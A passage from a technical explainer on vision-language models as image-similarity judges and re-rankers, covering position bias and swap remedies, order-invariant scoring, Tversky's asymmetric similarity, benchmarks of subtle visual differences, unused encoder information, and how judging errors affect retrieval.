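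These mechanisms do not predict which position a model will favour. Qwen3-VL-4B favoured the first image in Seo's test, while Gemini favoured the last option in Vu and colleagues' test. *Where the Image Sits* (2026) describes a similar uncertainty about where to put an image in relation to the text. Placing the image last puts it next to the answer, which might help, but models may do better with the order used in training. Earlier research found that VLMs that write out their answers do worse when the image comes last.

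Larger models seem less affected by the order of the images. Seo's 4B model favored the first image, but the 8B model did not. Seo compressed the 8B model to save memory, but the 4B model still favored the first image under the same compression, so compression does not explain the difference. In Vu and colleagues' test, the smallest judge was the least consistent.

There is also evidence from text-only models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in multiple-choice questions. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, averaged over four prompt styles, was 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.8 for Qwen3-32B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Asking Qwen3-1.7B to think step by step cut its gap from 15.3 points to 5.1, and models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

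This study measured accuracy at each position, so it can detect a preference for a position but not the inconsistency that Seo found in the 8B model. Reasoning does not always keep image judges consistent either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a detailed comparison before each of its contradictory verdicts.

### What a swap can fix

Suppose a judge makes 100 forced choices. On 30 of them it picks the first candidate regardless of the images. On the other 70 it bases its choice on the images and is right 90% of the time. If the correct answer comes first in half of the questions, the judge gets 15 of the 30 and 63 of the 70 right, for an accuracy of 78%.

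A judge's score depends heavily on the position of the correct answers. The same judge would score 93% if they always came first and 63% if they always came second. A test that does not randomize or balance the order can therefore make a judge look much better or worse than it is.

Now suppose the judge answers every question again with the two candidates swapped. All 30 position-driven verdicts switch to the other image, while the remaining 70 stay the same. Keeping only the unchanged verdicts gives an accuracy of 90% on 70% of the pairs.

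The swap shows which 30 verdicts are unreliable, but not what the right answers are. Accuracy goes back to 78% if a coin flip decides those pairs, and rises to 91.5% if a person who is right 95% of the time decides them. The swap does not detect the judge's seven stable mistakes, so they remain in either case.

Random guesses are harder to catch than answers that follow position. If the judge guessed on those 30 pairs instead of following position, about half of its guesses would agree after the swap. About 85 verdicts would remain, and only 83% would be right. More runs would expose more of the guesses, but repeating the question in the same order would not expose a judge that follows position, because it would give the same answer every time. A careful procedure therefore needs both swaps and repeated runs.

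### What the remedies cost

Testing two images in both orders doubles the number of requests. Three images have six possible orders and four have 24. Wang and colleagues used all six orders when they asked for the odd one out. Rotating the images so that each appears once in every position takes only four requests for four images.

Averaging a pair's scores from the two image orders can hide a serious disagreement, since a 10 and a 1 average to 5.5, which looks like an ordinary score. It is safer to also record the gap between the two scores and treat a large gap as a sign that the judgment is unreliable.

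Sargent and colleagues combined swaps with repeated runs, which takes more requests. They used two orders and three random seeds, so each pair of compressed images took six requests. For each seed, they added the two ratings and kept only which image the total favored, so a strong preference in one order could outweigh a weak one in the other. Training used about 2,560 new examples every 250 steps for 8,000 steps, or roughly 490,000 requests if each example was one pair.

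Pooling the VLM's answers helped only slightly in that case. Without it, the measured difference between the rebuilt and original images rose from 67.8 to 68.4. Both versions also used the LPIPS filter, which may have already removed many of the bad verdicts.

Voting over different orders has had mixed results. In Seo's test, a vote over three orders raised the average rating of the 4B model's choices from 0.77 to 0.795, but each decision took 10.6 seconds instead of 3.5. In Vu and colleagues' test, voting lowered the accuracy of five of the six judges (by 8.7 points for Gemma-4-E4B). Part of the drop comes from counting every tied vote as wrong. On a question with two options, a judge that changes its answer when the order changes always produces a tie, so it gets no credit, whereas a single answer would be right about half the time.

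Another remedy is to abstain whenever the orders disagree. This worked well for the 4B model, which chose the same image in all three orders on 40% of requests. Those choices were rated 0.14 above random choice on average. On the other 60%, its original choices were rated 0.03 below random, so discarding them lost little.

The same rule was much less useful for the 8B model. It would have discarded 43% of the requests, even though the model's choices on those were still 0.07 better than random. Seo concludes that builders need to retest such a filter whenever they change the judge, and to look at the decisions it rejects as well as the ones it keeps.

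Agreement between two judges can be misleading if they have similar biases. Seo's second judge, SmolVLM2-2.2B, picked one of the first two images 93% of the time. On requests where it agreed with Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen's choices were 0.06 worse than random.

Builders who can train their own judge can also vary the order of the options in its training data. Vu and colleagues trained Gemma-4-E4B on questions with the options in every rotation, so that the right answer appeared in every position. Its accuracy on questions from unseen papers rose from 50.4% to 61.0%, and its bias toward the last option decreased. The training also taught the model which outputs authors prefer, so not all of the gain comes from the varied order.

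### A model with no first image

TPIPS is designed to give the same score whichever image comes first. Its most accurate version processes both images together, as an ordinary VLM does, but Wang and colleagues changed three parts of the model to remove the effect of order.

- **Positions.** An ordinary VLM gives the second image a later position than the first. In TPIPS, matching patches have the same position, so the top-left patch of one image has the same coordinates as the top-left patch of the other.
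- **Attention.** Patches of each image can draw on all the patches of both images, instead of only on those that come earlier in the sequence. They can also draw on the text that names the aspect.
- **Readout.** Two extra tokens at the end collect the results. They start out identical and have the same position, but one reads only from the first image's patches and the other only from the second's. Both can read the text.

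The score is the cosine similarity between the final vectors at the two extra tokens. Swapping the images only swaps these vectors, which leaves the score unchanged. If both images are the same file, the two tokens receive identical information, so their vectors are equal and the score is exactly 1. The model does not have to learn either property. Because the order of the images does not affect the score, one request is enough where an ordinary judge needs two.

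The model can still compare the images despite the restriction on the extra tokens, because the first image's patches already contain information from the second by the time an extra token reads from them.

The version of TPIPS that embeds each image separately is also symmetric. It agreed with people slightly less than the joint version did, by 0.6 points on the odd-one-out questions and 1.4 points on the forced choices. It is better suited to searching large collections because a search engine can compute and store the embeddings in advance, although each aspect needs its own set.

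This approach requires access to the model's internals, so people who use GPT or Gemini through an online service can't use it. Training the joint version took eight hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Symmetry also does not correct errors that are the same in both orders, such as TPIPS's tendency to confuse the number of objects with the kind of object.

### Is human similarity symmetric?

People's judgments of similarity are not always symmetric, so it might seem acceptable for a model's scores to change when the images swap places. The classic account is Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977). People say that an ellipse is like a circle, but rarely that a circle is like an ellipse. In one experiment, 66 of 69 students preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the same sentence with the countries reversed.

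Ratings showed the same pattern. Tversky gave two groups of 67 students the same 16 pairs of geometric figures and asked how similar the left figure was to the right one. The second group saw each pair with left and right reversed. The average rating was higher when the more prominent figure, meaning the more regular or more complex one, was on the right.

Tversky's explanation, the contrast model, treats each object as a set of features. If A and B are the features of objects a and b, then

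S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B is the set of features that a and b share, A − B is the set that only a has, and B − A is the set that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise the similarity, and features that only one object has lower it.

The asymmetry comes from α and β. Tversky expected α to be larger than β because people focus on a when they judge how similar a is to b. Suppose a simple sketch and a detailed photograph of the same car share six equally prominent features, while the sketch has one feature of its own and the photograph has five. Let θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

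- Similarity of the sketch to the photograph: 6 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = 4.25
- Similarity of the photograph to the sketch: 6 − 0.5 × 5 − 0.25 × 1 = 3.25

If the question is instead how similar the two are to each other, neither is the focus. Tversky expected α and β to be equal in that case, which makes the formula symmetric. Most prompts for pair scores ask this kind of question, so by Tversky's account the order of the images should not affect the scores.

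The effect of order is less clear when the question gives no direction but people still see or hear one item first. Tversky re-examined an experiment in which 598 people heard two Morse code signals and said whether they were the same. They were more likely to confuse a short signal followed by a long one than the reverse. Tversky took this to mean that people focus on the first signal. A VLM trained on human writing might likewise focus on the first image.

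Even so, that would not justify leaving the order effect in. A program usually sets the order of the images, which has nothing to do with what the user wants to know. Human asymmetry also depends on which object is more prominent, so it does not justify favoring the first image regardless of its content. Tversky's argument does not apply to the two candidates in a forced choice, because both have the same role in the comparison with the reference.

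A directed question can still be useful. *Learning an adaptation function to assess image visual similarities* (Risser-Maroix, Marzouki and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a zucchini that looks like a penguin, though most people would not say the penguin looks like the zucchini. The researchers' dataset of 6,016 lookalike pairs did not record which image resembled which, so they had to use cosine similarity, which is symmetric, and TPIPS has the same limit.

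An ordinary VLM can answer a directed question if the prompt assigns the roles in words, as in "How closely does the sketch resemble the photograph?" Reversing the roles may change the answer. Changing only the order of the images in the prompt should not, and a builder can check this by running the prompt with the images in each order.

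## Differences that VLM judges miss

A judge can give the same answer whichever order the images are shown in and still be wrong because it missed an important difference. For example, if an editing program repaints a car as requested but also deletes its wing mirror, a judge that misses the deletion may score the edit 10 out of 10 in both orders.

### Ten kinds of small difference

MLLM-CompBench (Kil et al., 2024) was an early test of how well VLMs compare pictures. It covers eight kinds of difference, but its pairs usually show different subjects or settings, and GPT-4o handles them easily.

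*VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) contains about 13,000 harder questions on pairs of nearly identical pictures. The pictures come from six domains: everyday photographs, video games, aerial views, factory inspection, chest X-rays and computer-drawn shapes. Many pairs are two frames of the same video. In others, an image editor recoloured or removed one object, and people checked the result. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of the 12 models tested, and for people, who answered a random tenth of the questions.

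| Kind of difference | Typical question | Chance | GPT-4o | GPT-5-thinking | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Which defect is larger? | 35.9% | 51.5% | 83.6% | 92% |
| State | Which apple is peeled more? | 50% | 73.6% | 80.7% | 93% |
| Emotion | Which face shows more anger? | 50% | 89.5% | 93.1% | 93% |
| Time | Which frame happened first? | 50% | 52.7% | 60.2% | 93% |
| Position | In which image is the horse further left? | 36.6% | 42.4% | 59.9% | 95% |
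| Existence | What has disappeared? | 23.2% | 60.6% | 85.4% | 97% |
| Quantity | Which image has more people? | 48.9% | 58.2% | 79.9% | 97% |
| Quality | Which image has less blur or noise? | 50% | 72.4% | 84.8% | 99% |
| Viewpoint | Which way did the camera move? | 42.1% | 51.4% | 68.5% | 98% |
| Action | In which image is the dog jumping? | 50% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 98% |
| Average | | 43.3% | 61.6% | 77.8% | 95.5% |

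GPT-5-thinking had the highest average score of the 12 models. This was 66% of the way from chance to the human average, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. GPT-5-thinking got 85% of the way on attributes such as colour and size, but only 24% on the order of events.

Not all of these weaknesses matter to a similarity judge, which rarely has to determine which of two frames came first. Position and viewpoint matter more, for example when a user wants to check whether an edit has preserved a car's pose. But many of the questions about position and viewpoint require the model to identify the direction of a change. A model can detect that the camera moved and still confuse left with right, so its score may understate how often it detected the movement.

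Kim and colleagues tested how small a difference GPT-4o could detect by drawing scenes of coloured shapes and varying one or two properties at a time, with 100 pairs for each setting. GPT-4o needed a brightness change of about 25% to get more than 70% of the colour questions right, and at 5% it was close to guessing. When an object appeared or disappeared, it was almost always right in scenes of up to four objects, but its accuracy fell below 60% in scenes of more than 32. GPT-4o recognized camera movements more easily in scenes with more objects, probably because more of them shifted together.

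### The same object or a lookalike

Some uses depend on whether two pictures show the same individual thing. A generated picture of someone's dog has to show that dog, and a shopper looking for a spare part needs the exact model. In an example from *Same or Not?* (Marsili, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL called two vacuum cleaners of the same brand and colour identical, although their handles, bases and dust containers had different shapes.

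The TWIN dataset has 561,000 pairs of pictures of 1,836 household objects, mostly taken from customers' product photographs. The task is to tell whether both pictures in a pair show the same object. To find hard pairs of different objects, the researchers used CLIP embeddings to shortlist objects that look alike, and people chose the final pairs. The researchers also used an image generator to make more lookalikes, such as a copy of a loudspeaker without its red logo.

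A separate test, FGVQA, has 12,000 questions about products, artworks, landmarks, birds, and other animals and plants. Half show two pictures and ask whether they match. The other half show a reference and three candidates and ask how many candidates match the reference. Guessing would get 50% of the first half right and 25% of the second.

| Model | All of FGVQA | Household objects, one pair | Household objects, three candidates |
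|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.1% | 92.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.2% | 89.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53.0% | 70.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on TWIN | 67.0% | 88.9% | 45.7% |

Judging three candidates requires three comparisons, so some drop in accuracy is unavoidable. If GPT-4o judged each candidate separately and was right 92.2% of the time, it would get all three right in 0.922³ = 78% of cases, not far from its actual 71%. The same calculation gives 70% for the trained Qwen model, which scored only 46%. It was trained only on single pairs and seems to become much less accurate when the prompt contains more pictures. Showing a model like this one candidate at a time would probably work better.

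### Blur, noise and obvious differences

*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether VLMs can identify damage to a picture. It covers six categories of distortion at five levels of severity, and each question offers four answers that combine a type with a level, such as moderate Gaussian blur or moderate lens blur. Each question shows the damaged picture without the original. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well VLMs compare pictures, because a model that can't name the type of blur may still pick the sharper of two copies. The quality questions in the table above, where GPT-5-thinking scored 14 points below people, are closer to what a similarity judge does.

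*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) uses deliberate alterations to look for blind spots in VLMs that evaluate other models' output. Human annotators audit the material.

VLMs have also failed to spot differences that are obvious to people. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) tested whether models could find the item that stands out from the rest in colour, orientation or size. GPT-4o was right only 46% of the time.

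### Three causes of a missed difference

Suppose a judge scores two photographs of a car 10 out of 10 for similarity, although the car faces left in one and right in the other. The image encoder may have lost the direction, so the rest of the model could not recover it. Or the encoder may have kept the direction, but the language model failed to use it. Or the language model could have used it, but the prompt was only to rate how similar the pictures were, and the judge treated direction as unimportant.

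Two tests can distinguish these causes. One is to ask the model directly whether the cars face the same way. The other is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the cars' direction from the encoder's output.

| Cause | Direct question | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder lost the detail | Wrong answer | Fails |
| The language model did not use it | Wrong answer | Succeeds |
| The prompt did not ask for it | Right answer | Succeeds |

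A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the detail may be present in a form that the probe can't detect. Probes also require access to the model's internals. With GPT or Gemini, a builder can identify a problem with the prompt but can't easily tell the other two causes apart.

### Comparing VLMs with their own encoders

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with the image encoders inside them. Each VLM connected one of four encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP, to the same language model, Vicuna 1.5. Training had left the encoders unchanged, so any difference in performance between a VLM and its encoder had to come from what happened after the encoder.

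The researchers tested encoders alone using a calculation suited to each task. For matching points, they compared the embeddings of small patches by cosine similarity. For artistic style, they compared which texture features tended to occur together. To find the odd one out, they picked the image with the lowest average similarity to the others. Only the depth task required training an extra component. The table shows the results for DINOv2, and its last column gives the VLM's score when it received a blank image.

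| Task | Chance | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point after a change of light or viewpoint | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part on two objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which object is closer to the camera | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Choose the picture closer to a reference in style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
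| Find the odd object among three or four | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The last two tasks are a forced choice and an odd-one-out question, the same formats that similarity judges use. On style, CLIP alone scored 76.1%, even higher than DINOv2, but the VLM built on CLIP scored only 53.8%.

The researchers then ran three experiments to find the cause:

- **Reading later layers.** They repeated the encoder's calculations on the image vectors at each stage of the VLM. The information generally survived, although for DINOv2 it dropped sharply in the last layer on two tasks, including style.
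- **Tuning the prompt.** They added up to ten trainable vectors to the start of the prompt and adjusted them on 1,000 examples of each task. This helped only slightly.
- **Training one part at a time.** They trained the encoder, the connecting layer or the language model on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks.

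These results suggest that the language model fails to use what the encoder provides. One objection is that the researchers picked the right calculation for each task, while the VLM had to work out what to do from a question in words. Fitting the prompt to the task did not fix the VLM's failure, which partly answers this objection. But the original questions already described the task, so the experiment tested only whether they were badly worded. It doesn't rule out that a vague question such as "how similar are these?" makes a judge ignore a detail it could have used.

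These VLMs are also old and weak. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, but those models are outdated too.

Several other studies of open models also found that later parts of the model leave visual information unused. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), probes on the encoders of two VLMs solved simple puzzles with circles at least 99.47% of the time, while the VLMs' own answers were often wrong. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found unused visual information on all four tasks it examined. In the encoder comparison by Feizi and colleagues, plain encoders roughly matched the closed VLMs on most altered photographs, which fits this pattern.

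### How many errors come from unused details

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each kind of failure occurs. They asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. When a model gave a wrong answer, such as "green" for a red traffic light, they checked whether its internal vectors contained the right answer.

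The probe uses each image patch's vector to rank the words in the model's vocabulary. If "red" ranks above most other colours in the patches that show the traffic light, this counts as evidence that the model encoded the colour. By this measure, the right answer was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Probes make mistakes, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the model encoded the detail, and m the share in which the probe finds no evidence of it. They added noise to the object in each picture and measured the same share again, which can be written m₋. They assumed that the probe finds nothing at least this often when the detail is truly missing. Truly missing details account for 1 − μ of the errors, so

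m ≥ (1 − μ) × m₋, which gives μ ≥ 1 − m / m₋

For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and the published lower bound is 77.5%, so m₋ was about 69%. Qwen's lower bound is 61.0%.

The researchers also increased the language model's attention to the part of the image showing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but most errors remained, and the method requires knowing in advance where the object is.

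Kim and colleagues got a comparable result with two images by drawing boxes around the areas where the pixels differed most. The boxes raised GPT-5-main's accuracy on objects that appear or disappear from 75.4% to 86.5%. A box adds no detail to the object inside it, so the model could probably already make out many of these objects but had not focused on the right areas. The boxes lowered accuracy on image quality from 84.5% to 77.8%, since blur or a change in brightness affects the whole picture.

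Other errors may come from how the pictures are given to the model. Joining the two pictures side by side into one image lowered GPT-5-main's average accuracy from 71.3% to 68.2%, and its accuracy on quantity by almost eight percentage points. Wang and colleagues joined pictures this way when they compared VLMs with people, so their results may slightly understate what the models can do.

### Details that are hard to name

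The errors that Veikherman and colleagues studied all involve properties with common names, but two shades of red or two slightly different handles may have no separate names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) proposes that VLMs tend to label what is in the images and compare the labels. In its experiments, models matched things much better when the things had names, even though probes showed that the necessary visual information was present either way. Teaching the models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap.

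Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, trace such failures to a mismatch between pictures and language. A VLM has a connecting layer, or adapter, that translates the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can process, often by a linear map. If v stands for a concept's vector in the image encoder and w for its vector in the language model, an exact linear map exists only if every relation between the image vectors also holds between the language vectors:

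if Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0, then Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

For example, if the image vector for "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes", the same sum has to work for the word vectors.

The researchers found that many such relations don't carry over. They tested 15,455 analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. Every text model placed the right answer among its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. Similarities also differed between text and images. The captions of two photographs of small birds on branches had a cosine similarity of 0.97, while the photographs scored −0.06. A judge that relied on what a caption would mention could rate these photographs as nearly identical.

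Gideoni and colleagues argue that larger models won't remove this mismatch, because pictures and text contain different information. The word "green" does not specify a shade. However, the theorem rules out only an exact linear map, and an approximate one may be good enough for most purposes. Large mismatches are also uncommon. In COCO, image similarity and caption similarity differed by more than 0.4 in about 2% of pairs.

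To test the practical effect, the researchers trained a LLaVA model after removing all examples of a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from its image-and-text data. The encoder and the language model had each learned these concepts in earlier training. The combined model named them in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when trained on the full data. So a combined model may still miss a detail that both parts can represent if few captions mention it.

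Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders. Models did better on four tests of known VLM weaknesses when their encoders organized concepts more like the language model. One of these tests involves telling apart pictures that CLIP encodes similarly. On two reasoning tests, there was almost no correlation between this alignment and scores, which suggests that the better-aligned encoders were not simply better at everything. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that fixing the mismatch would remove the failures.

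### Judges that hardly use the picture

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* examined judges that choose the better of two written answers to a question about a picture. On the comparisons from Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the picture and 65.5% without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 66.9% and 64.9%.

The study attributes this to informativeness bias, a preference for the answer that gives more explanation and detail, even if the picture contradicts it. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, and 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. The overall score hid this problem because the more informative answer was the right choice in about two-thirds of the comparisons. The judges frequently gave the correct answer when asked the question directly,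 then chose the wrong one when judging.

A method called BIRCH reduces the bias by having the judge correct both answers against the picture, merge them into a reference, and then compare the original answers with it. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose to 75.8% overall, and to 45.3% on the comparisons where people had preferred the less informative answer. In a timing test with another model, BIRCH roughly doubled the time per judgment.

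Little of this applies directly to comparing pictures, because a judge of two images has no written answers to rely on. In Vu and colleagues' test, accuracy dropped to about chance when the images were blank. The bias could return if the judge first writes its own description and then relies on it instead of the pictures. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-main describe the differences in one request and answer the question in the next, it often reported no difference and then answered wrongly, even though it could still see both pictures. Its average accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 71.3% when it answered directly and 73.1% when it reasoned and answered in a single reply.

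The same researchers had models describe the differences between two pictures without asking them a specific question. Another model judged only 43% of the descriptions from GPT-5-thinking, the best performer, to be correct. This score isn't directly comparable with its 77.8% on multiple-choice questions, but it suggests that a prompt naming what to compare would prevent some of the misses.

### What training and newer models change

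The language model does not always waste visual information. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) limited how much information the image patches in three CLIP-based VLMs could exchange. This made the visual features poorer, but the language model largely made up for the loss.

Training on comparisons also helps. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,300 of their questions, which raised its average accuracy on the rest from 59.4% to 69.5%. Accuracy rose by 19 points on quantity and 15 on image quality, but by only 7.5 on position and 2.3 on the order of events. The training and test questions came from the same sources, so the model may have learned some patterns specific to the dataset as well as how to compare images better.

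The gains from TWIN are stronger evidence because they extend to unfamiliar subjects. Marsili and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B only on household objects and rewarded it only for a correct yes or no, but its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 75.1% on birds and from 54.4% to 73.7% on other animals and plants. The gains depended on the lookalike pairs. In a smaller experiment, training with lookalikes raised accuracy on household objects from 50.1% to 65.3%, while training with randomly chosen non-matching pairs raised it only to 51.1%. Accuracy on household objects also increased with the amount of data, from 48.5% after training on 5,000 pairs to 67.3% after training on all 561,000.

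Marsili and colleagues found that training also improved the encoder, since a probe's accuracy at identifying cat and dog breeds rose from 75.0% to 79.1%. For birds, the probe's accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 72.4%, but the model's answers improved by 14 points. Most of that gain therefore probably came from better use of what the encoder already provided. TPIPS also improved when only its language part was trained.

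A smaller model, InternVL3.5-1B, gained only 2.9 points from the same training on TWIN, so good data may not be enough for a very small judge.

Newer general-purpose models have also improved without training specifically for comparison. GPT-5-thinking beat GPT-4o by 32 points on attributes and 25 on objects that appear or disappear. In Wan and colleagues' test, the three best models of 2026 recognized more than 80% of subtle changes to texture and colour. The older studies of encoders and probes explain how a VLM can miss a difference, but they no longer show how often the best models do. GPT-5-thinking, a 2025 model, was still weak on position and viewpoint, so a builder whose task depends on these should test them separately in any newer judge.

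## What judging errors do to re-ranking and retrieval

When a model misses a detail in a pair of pictures, it gives that pair the wrong similarity score. In a search system, the error can also affect which pictures users see, because each step works only with what the previous step passed on.

Suppose a driver photographs a broken wing mirror and searches a shop's million product pictures for the same part. A fast embedding search keeps 100 candidates, and a VLM re-ranker reorders them. The shop then shows the driver the top five pictures, or puts them into the prompt of another VLM that answers questions about parts.

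Suppose the fast search includes the right mirror in its list of 100 candidates in 80% of searches, the re-ranker moves it into the top five in 90% of those, and the last step makes good use of it 90% of the time. The whole system then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, of searches. A perfect re-ranker would raise this only to 72%, because it can't restore a picture that the fast search dropped. An imperfect re-ranker can improve the order of the candidates, but it can also make it worse. The last step can sometimes ignore a wrong picture in the top five, but if the re-ranker pushes the right mirror from third place to thirtieth, the last step never receives it.

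### What the fast search loses

Song, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *CORE* that embeddings often fail to record which colour belongs to which object. A search for "a white plate and a black chair" should not return a black plate and a white chair, but embeddings may not distinguish the two scenes because they contain the same objects and colours. In one such case, an embedding model could not separate two candidates, while a re-ranker based on the same VLM ranked them correctly.

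The same gap appears in benchmark results, which are stronger evidence than a single case. The table compares Alibaba's Qwen3-VL embedding model and re-ranker with the general-purpose VLM they were built on. All three have 8 billion parameters, and the tests involve matching images with text.

| Model | Swapped attributes or objects | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 55.7% | 38.9% |
| Re-ranker | 81.6% | 26.1% |
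| General-purpose VLM | 72.6% | 73.9% |

The re-ranker can therefore correct many mix-ups of colour and object if the right picture is on the short list. But it does worse than the embedding model on negation, such as a search for a kitchen without a microwave. The general-purpose VLM handles negation much better, so the loss probably comes from the training that turned it into a re-ranker. Song and colleagues' re-ranker reached 69.8% after further training on their own data.

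Song and colleagues suspect that reducing a scene to one short list of numbers, called an embedding, loses the link between objects and attributes. Cutting the embeddings from 1,536 numbers to 512 lowered accuracy on swapped attributes from 62.3% to 58.9%, but hardly affected accuracy on questions in which a different attribute replaced the right one. They acknowledge that this test of one model does not prove the cause.

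They also trained the embedding model to imitate the re-ranker's scores. Each training example had five generated pictures, ranging from a full match to an unrelated scene, with wrong attributes and wrong objects in between. Accuracy on swaps rose from 55.7% to 63.6%, still 18 points below the re-ranker. A better embedding model reduces the problem, but the fast search can still drop the right picture before it reaches the re-ranker.

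Older encoders make the same mistake. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tested plain CLIP search with text queries and found that 10% of the top ten results had the right attributes on the wrong objects.

Searches that start from a picture may be less affected than searches that start from text. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can recover which attributes belong together within images or within text, and traces the failures to matching images with text. However, a fast search uses cosine similarity, which may give little weight to information that a trained classifier can extract.

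The position of a detail can also affect retrieval. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, divided captions into six parts, moved one part at a time and masked the rest. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, found the right image 58% of the time when the caption's first part was at the beginning and 28% when it was at the end. They also divided images into seven parts. Most parts worked best at the beginning or end of the patch sequence, although the subject of a photograph is usually near the middle. Real images and captions have no masked parts, so the effect on an ordinary search may be smaller.

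### How much re-ranking helps

The best evidence on comparing images with images comes from Tharwat, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2026), in *Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval*. They gave Qwen2.5-VL a query photograph and a candidate, and asked whether exactly the same object appeared in both. They computed the score from the model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "0". The main test, ILIAS, has 1,232 queries and mixes the right pictures with 100 million others. A fast search selected the top 1,000 candidates.

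*PinPoint* (Mahadev, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 7-billion-parameter model at Pinterest. Each of its 7,635 queries combines one or two pictures with an instruction, such as "change the shirt to blue".

Both groups report mean average precision. For each query, this measure averages the share of results that are correct up to and including each correct picture. If the only two correct pictures are ranked first and fourth, the query scores (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 75%. The table gives the average over all queries.

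| Test | What the re-ranker compares | Fast search alone | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAS, 7B model | Image with image | 33.4% | 54.4% |
| ILIAS, 3B model | Image with image | 33.4% | 25.3% |
| Products | Image with image | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| Landmarks | Image with image | 60.7% | 68.1% |
| PinPoint, 7B model | Image and text with image | 22.4% | 29.0% |

The gain on ILIAS is large for a model not trained for the task, but the smaller model of the same family gave worse results than no re-ranking. Larger models brought little more improvement, with the 32-billion-parameter version scoring 52.0%. On landmarks, a small re-ranker trained on landmarks reached 79.5%, well ahead of the VLM.

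The prompt mattered almost as much as the model. When Tharwat and colleagues replaced their specific question with one that asked only whether the candidate was "similar" to the query, the result on ILIAS fell from 54.4% to 41.0%. Rewording the specific question changed little. The vague prompt removed most of the benefit, probably because many wrong candidates are similar to the query in some way.

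Re-ranking also made some individual searches worse, especially those with motion blur or a large change of lighting. When the researchers scrambled the position information for the patches of both images, the result fell by only 2.8 points, so the model seems to rely much more on what the patches look like than on how they fit together. This helps when something hides part of an object, but could be a weakness when two products differ only in how their parts are arranged.

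PinPoint's collection includes deliberate near-misses, such as a red wallet when the right answer is a red handbag. For the system in the table, re-ranking cut the share of near-misses in the top ten results from 9.1% to 5.6%. Re-ranking helped more when the first search was weak. It raised the score of a CLIP-based search from 4.4% to 8.7%, but the score of a search that used descriptions written by GPT-5 rose only from 26.6% to 27.2%.

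Re-ranking also made PinPoint's results depend more on wording. Mahadev and colleagues wrote six versions of each instruction and measured the gap between the best and worst scores. For the system in the table, the average gap grew from 16.2 to 19.1 points.

After re-ranking, queries with two reference pictures scored 6.7%, against 32.4% for queries with one. Mahadev and colleagues conclude that re-ranking did not help the two-picture queries, but their table gives the same figures before and after re-ranking for both kinds of query. The "before" figures appear to be copies of the "after" figures, because their average, weighted by the number of queries, is 29.0%, which is the overall score after re-ranking. The size of any gain is therefore unknown.

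All these gains depend on the length of the short list. Tharwat and colleagues found that results on ILIAS kept improving as the list grew to 5,000 candidates, so some of the right pictures must have been far down the first ranking. A longer list recovers more of them but takes more requests.

### Cost, ties and cycles with 100 candidates

Re-ranking 100 candidates takes 100 requests if the judge scores each one separately. It takes 9,900 if the judge compares every pair in both orders to reduce position bias. Mahadev and colleagues measured about 120 milliseconds per candidate on one graphics processor. If requests run one at a time at that speed, separate scoring takes 12 seconds. Pairwise comparison would take about 20 minutes, even if comparing two candidates took no longer than scoring one.

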